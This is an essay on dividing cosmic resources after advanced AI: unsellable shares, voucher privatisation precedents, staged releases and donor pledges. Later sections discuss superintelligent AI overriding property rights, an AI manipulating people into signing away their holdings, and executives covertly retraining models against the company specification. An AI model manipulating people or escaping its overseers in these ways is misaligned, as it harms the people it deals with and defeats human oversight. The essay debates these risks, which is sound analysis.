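*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* proposes giving everyone an allocation that they can never sell, lease for a thousand years or use as collateral. Its main reason is that galaxies could buy years of life as well as luxuries. The law already restricts some transfers of this kind. Americans cannot sign over their Social Security benefits, and most countries ban the sale of organs.

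The post acknowledges that banning people from selling their share would block trades that benefit both sides, but it compares such a sale to selling oneself into slavery, which the law forbids even if the person agrees. The comparison is strongest for someone who would sell everything, because a person who sells one of two galaxies still has 100 billion stars and gives up little freedom.

A complete ban on transfers would also prevent some useful insurance. Forethought imagines that Beth agrees to give Bill resources if private ownership of space resources begins by 2060, and that Bill agrees to do the same for her if it does not. Bill's preferences are closer to linear, so he is happy to gamble on getting more of space. Beth gives up resources if she has plenty and gains some if she would otherwise have less. A ban would prevent this deal if her galaxies were all she had to offer.

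A partial ban on selling shares would keep most of the benefits of trade. If everyone received an equal share of the whole endowment, the law could let people sell all but their last 24 million stars. Anyone who traded away 99.99% of their share would still have as much as policy C provides. This would prevent people from becoming poor by selling their shares, but it would not satisfy those who think that every extra galaxy adds years of life.

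The rules on selling could also affect how people behave before the division. The LessWrong post warns that if people expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they will take reckless bets and resist safety measures that delay their gains. The supplement raises a similar worry about people competing for bargaining power. Equal claims alone would not remove this incentive, because people could use a fortune made beforehand to buy others' galaxies afterwards. A minimum that nobody can sell would give people less reason to panic, though the most ambitious would still want the money to buy more.

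### What happened to Russia's vouchers

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* likens tradable claims on cosmic resources to the vouchers Russia issued after the fall of the Soviet Union. Ordinary Russians got stakes in state companies but mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had gained control. History supports the warning about cheap sales, but those sales were only part of the reason ownership became so concentrated.

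Starting in October 1992, the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could sell it, put it into an investment fund or exchange it for shares in a company. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, so many people badly needed cash, and few had any idea what the companies were worth. Many sold their vouchers for very little, and some of the funds disappeared with what people had given them.

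Even people who kept their vouchers had trouble getting a controlling stake in a company, because the rules let its managers and workers buy 51% of it on favourable terms, and most companies chose this option. A ban on selling vouchers would also not have prevented the 1995 scheme that produced some of the largest fortunes. The Russian government gave banks shares in companies such as Yukos and Norilsk Nickel as security for loans. When it did not repay, the shares were auctioned, and several of the banks running the auctions got them cheaply for themselves or their allies.

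Czechoslovakia provides a closer test of giving people claims they cannot sell. In 1992, its citizens could buy books of voucher points for a small fee. They could not legally sell the points, but they could hand them over to investment funds, which collected about 70% of them in the first round. Although ownership was widespread on paper, a much smaller group made the decisions, and some fund managers stripped assets from the companies they controlled, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling".

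Owners of distant galaxies who stayed on Earth would face a similar problem, because they would need agents to send the probes, collect the energy and report honestly from millions of light years away. Those agents could take most of the benefit without buying the galaxy. A ban on sales would therefore need strict rules for agents and some way to check that they follow them.

In other ways, the comparison makes galaxy claims look worse than they are. Russians often sold because they were poor, whereas people in *AI 2040* already have $1.6 million a year. Buyers would also need enormous wealth. If all the claims together were worth as much as everything on Earth, buying half of them at that price would cost half of everything on Earth. People might still sell in large numbers at low prices, because nobody knows what a galaxy is worth and many might consider theirs useless.

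### Releasing the cosmos in stages

Dividing resources in stages would protect people from a single bad decision, as long as they could not sell their future shares in advance. If the first stage divided 10% of the resources equally among living people, each would get 24 billion stars. With logarithmic utility, that is worth 97% as much to them as an equal share of everything, so they could leave the later stages to other people and lose little.

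If each wait after the first century were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth release would come in 10 billion years. By then, more than 80% of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach for anyone who had waited to launch. Probes would therefore have to set off long before anyone knew who would own their destinations, and someone would have to look after the galaxies in the meantime. The supplement suggests a way to do this, which Forethought developed into its proposal for a nightwatchman on every probe.

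*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* suggests releasing resources by distance instead. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years of Earth now, and a later competition or civic process would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. If politically necessary, the first release could reflect existing wealth.

The first shell would contain only about 6 parts in a quadrillion of the endowment. It would have one star for every 700 people, so nobody could promise everyone a star until later rounds. An impartialist who gave this shell to the rich would give up almost no energy. But the shell includes the Solar System, and whoever owned that could control launches to everywhere else. The founders would need to keep the Solar System under shared control to prevent the first round from determining the results of all later rounds.

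Shells of equal thickness would also be very unequal in value. There would be about 16.5 million shells, containing an average of 1,200 galaxies each. Many of the nearer shells would be nearly empty, since Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away. The outermost would each contain about 3,600 galaxies. Releasing equal amounts of resources in each round would be fairer.

Dividing resources over many rounds, rather than once and permanently, would let people fix mistakes. However, those who did well in the early rounds could use their wealth to influence the rules for later ones. A commenter on the post argues that the rich often take from the poor legally, by paying for the laws they want. The author agrees that this could happen, and says the post argues only that a permanent underclass would be bad even if property rights held.

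Copying could also distort the later rounds. If everyone alive got an equal share, someone who made a million copies of themselves the day before would receive about a million shares. The author suggests counting copies as one person, but someone could instead create a million slightly different minds that shared their goals. The author replies that forcibly aligning one's descendants could violate the universal rights in the *AI 2040* epilogue. But a designer who chooses a mind's goals before it exists isn't forcing anyone who already exists, so those rights may not cover this case.

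One alternative is to postpone the division. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement of space and restricting how much anyone can take outside the Solar System in the meantime. Countries could ban ownership of certain resources, require international approval for claims, or make non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, US-led principles for exploring space. Impartialists would lose very little by waiting a century, but the restrictions would work only if the people most able to break them complied.

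### Whether ownership would survive superintelligence

If all these plans failed and a few oligarchs took nearly everything, people might still get the terraformed moons that Alexander joked about in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, paid for by Dario Amodei's pledge to give away a tenth of his wealth. Even if the donor owned only one galaxy, a tenth of its 100 billion stars would be enough to give everyone alive a star, with some left over. Giving away 0.3% of the galaxy, the fraction of their wealth that billionaires now give away each year, would still provide one star for every 28 people, who could share its planets and moons.

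The pledge's main weakness is that it depends on the donor. Amodei might not be the one who ends up owning galaxies, and other oligarchs may have promised nothing. The pledge is not legally binding, and the donor could change his mind over a very long life. People living on such a gift would have reason to keep him happy, even if they owned a moon.

Simon Lermen raises a more basic doubt in *On Owning Galaxies*. He expects superintelligent AI to destroy the system that enforces property rights. He mentions the Aztecs, whose wealth did not protect them from the Spanish. He also asks whether a chief executive who controlled a superintelligent AI would resign just because the board had a legal right to remove them. If there were many AIs, they might agree to respect each other's property, but humans would not be part of that agreement.

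Lermen adds that even an AI that respected contracts could get people to sign away everything they owned, because they would be far too unintelligent to bargain with it. This is a good argument for shares that nobody can sell. A clever enough AI might persuade people to repeal the ban on selling, but it would have to convince a whole society instead of one owner at a time.

Alexander agrees in the comments that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, and that an AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute all wealth. If AI instead followed its company's written specification, the existing economy might survive partly because nobody had time to replace it. He thinks a chief executive would find it hard to change the specification in secret. The executive would have to replace the safety team with loyal and extremely competent people, then retrain the company's models for months without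 anyone alerting the government.

Other commenters are less reassured. One points out that a company as a whole might align its AI to its own interests at everyone else's expense, without anyone having to deceive their colleagues. Another argues that a specification written for chatbots would not cover most of what a superintelligence could do, and that training an AI on a document does not make it want to follow the document. The same commenter notes that OpenAI's specification tells models not to act as enforcers of the law, which fits badly with the idea that they will uphold property rights. An AI could respect property without policing it, but someone else would then have to enforce property rights.

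The blog post *Dos Capital* lists several assumptions behind the prediction that successful investors will own galaxies. People must keep control of their decisions and invest sensibly even though AI is far smarter than they are, and governments must respect private property indefinitely, however much one person owns. The last condition is demanding, because a property right with a 99.99% chance of surviving each year has about a 50% chance of lasting 7,000 years. The farthest galaxies in a 0.01% share are 800 million light years away, so reaching them would take at least 800 million years.

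Lermen is right that a deed would not protect owners from a superintelligence that tried to take their property. But someone who controls an aligned AI could instruct it to give everyone a share, and people's security would then depend on the AI's goals and on who could change them. A plan for dividing space is therefore more useful as instructions for such an AI than as a list of owners.

### How the designs compare

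None of these designs is complete, and most say little about people born later.

| Design | Minimum per person | Can people sell it? | When people receive it | People born later | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in *AI 2040* | None after a sale | Yes, perhaps after a wait | At once, or in stages of 10% | Depends on who qualifies for later stages | Possibly a nightwatchman on every probe |
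| Unsellable shares, from the LessWrong post | The full share, size not specified | No | At once | Not specified | A legal ban on transfers |
| Shells of 1,000 light years, from the LessWrong post | Not specified | Not specified | One shell at a time | Could compete in later rounds | Not specified |
| Alexander's moon | One moon, as a gift | Not specified | When the donor chooses | Up to the donor | The donor's promise |
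| Policy C | 24 million stars | Not specified | Ideally agreed before anyone knows who will prevail | Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% | Stable institutions, perhaps with minds designed to support them |

Some of the designs would work well together. Everyone could have a minimum they could not sell, and later generations could divide most of the rest in stages. But this combination would fail if later generations could vote to take the minimum away.

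### Keeping the human share once humans are outnumbered

Shulman and Bostrom thought it would be harder to maintain a human share than to describe a good one. If the rest of the cosmos supported 3 × 10^45 digital minds, there would be more than 10^35 of them for every living person, so an ordinary democracy would give living people almost no influence. The nightwatchmen might not protect living people either, because Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the rules, for example after a vote by everyone.

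The digital majority would gain very little by taking the human share. Each mind running on 272 watts would get about 0.03 watts more. Honouring the share is like a tax of 0.01%, or $4 a year on an income of $40,000. A small group would have a much stronger motive. If a million conspirators seized the human share and divided it, each would get about 200 billion stars, or two galaxies' worth.

The majority would have its own reasons to stop a group that robbed humans, since that group might rob other minds next. Living people would therefore be safer under property rules that protected everyone than under a special privilege for humans. This would work only if digital minds had property and rights of their own, since minds with nothing to lose would have little reason to defend the rules.

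The other approach is to design most new minds to want to honour the arrangement. The design would have to be copied extremely reliably. Suppose each generation of minds passed the disposition on to 99.9% of its successors, and those who lost it never regained it. Half the population would have lost it after about 690 generations, or 58 years if a new generation appeared every month. If only one successor in a billion lost it, this would take about 58 million years, which is still short compared with the time needed to reach most galaxies.

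People disagree about whether it would be right to design minds this way. One argument in favour is that every mind starts out with dispositions it did not choose. Parents teach their children not to steal, and few people think this wrongs the children. A designer has to give a mind some attitude to other people's property, and leaving out respect for it is also a choice made on the mind's behalf.

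The objection is that the people who benefit from the arrangement would also manufacture the consent to it. Designers could use the same technique to create minds happy to be slaves, so the minds' agreement would not show that the terms were fair. Parents have much less control over how their children turn out, and children can come to reject what they learned.

Designers could meet part of this objection by limiting what they build in. They could make a mind unwilling to seize property by force but leave it free to think the human share unjust, say so, and campaign to change it. They could also create some minds without a special disposition towards humans, explain the arrangement to them, and ask whether they would accept it. Building respect for a 0.01% human share into other minds would be less troubling if most of these minds considered it reasonable, but if most rejected it, the designers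 would have a strong reason to change the terms.

Minds created a million years from now might reasonably object to people born before 2040 owning estates of 24 million stars each. Bostrom and his co-authors argue that everyone alive at the transition deserves something for the risk they bore, but this argument does not establish how much they deserve or for how long. The objection would be especially serious if new minds were short of energy while the estates went unused, since one estate could support about 3 × 10^31 minds at 272 watts each. It would be weaker if creators had to provide for every mind they made.

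The founders could reduce the conflict by making only part of the share permanent. For example, they could guarantee each living person one star forever and let later generations reconsider the other 24 million under strict rules. With logarithmic utility, a person left with one star would still have 68% of the utility they would get from an equal division of everything. Later generations would have to honour permanent claims on only 4 of every trillion stars.
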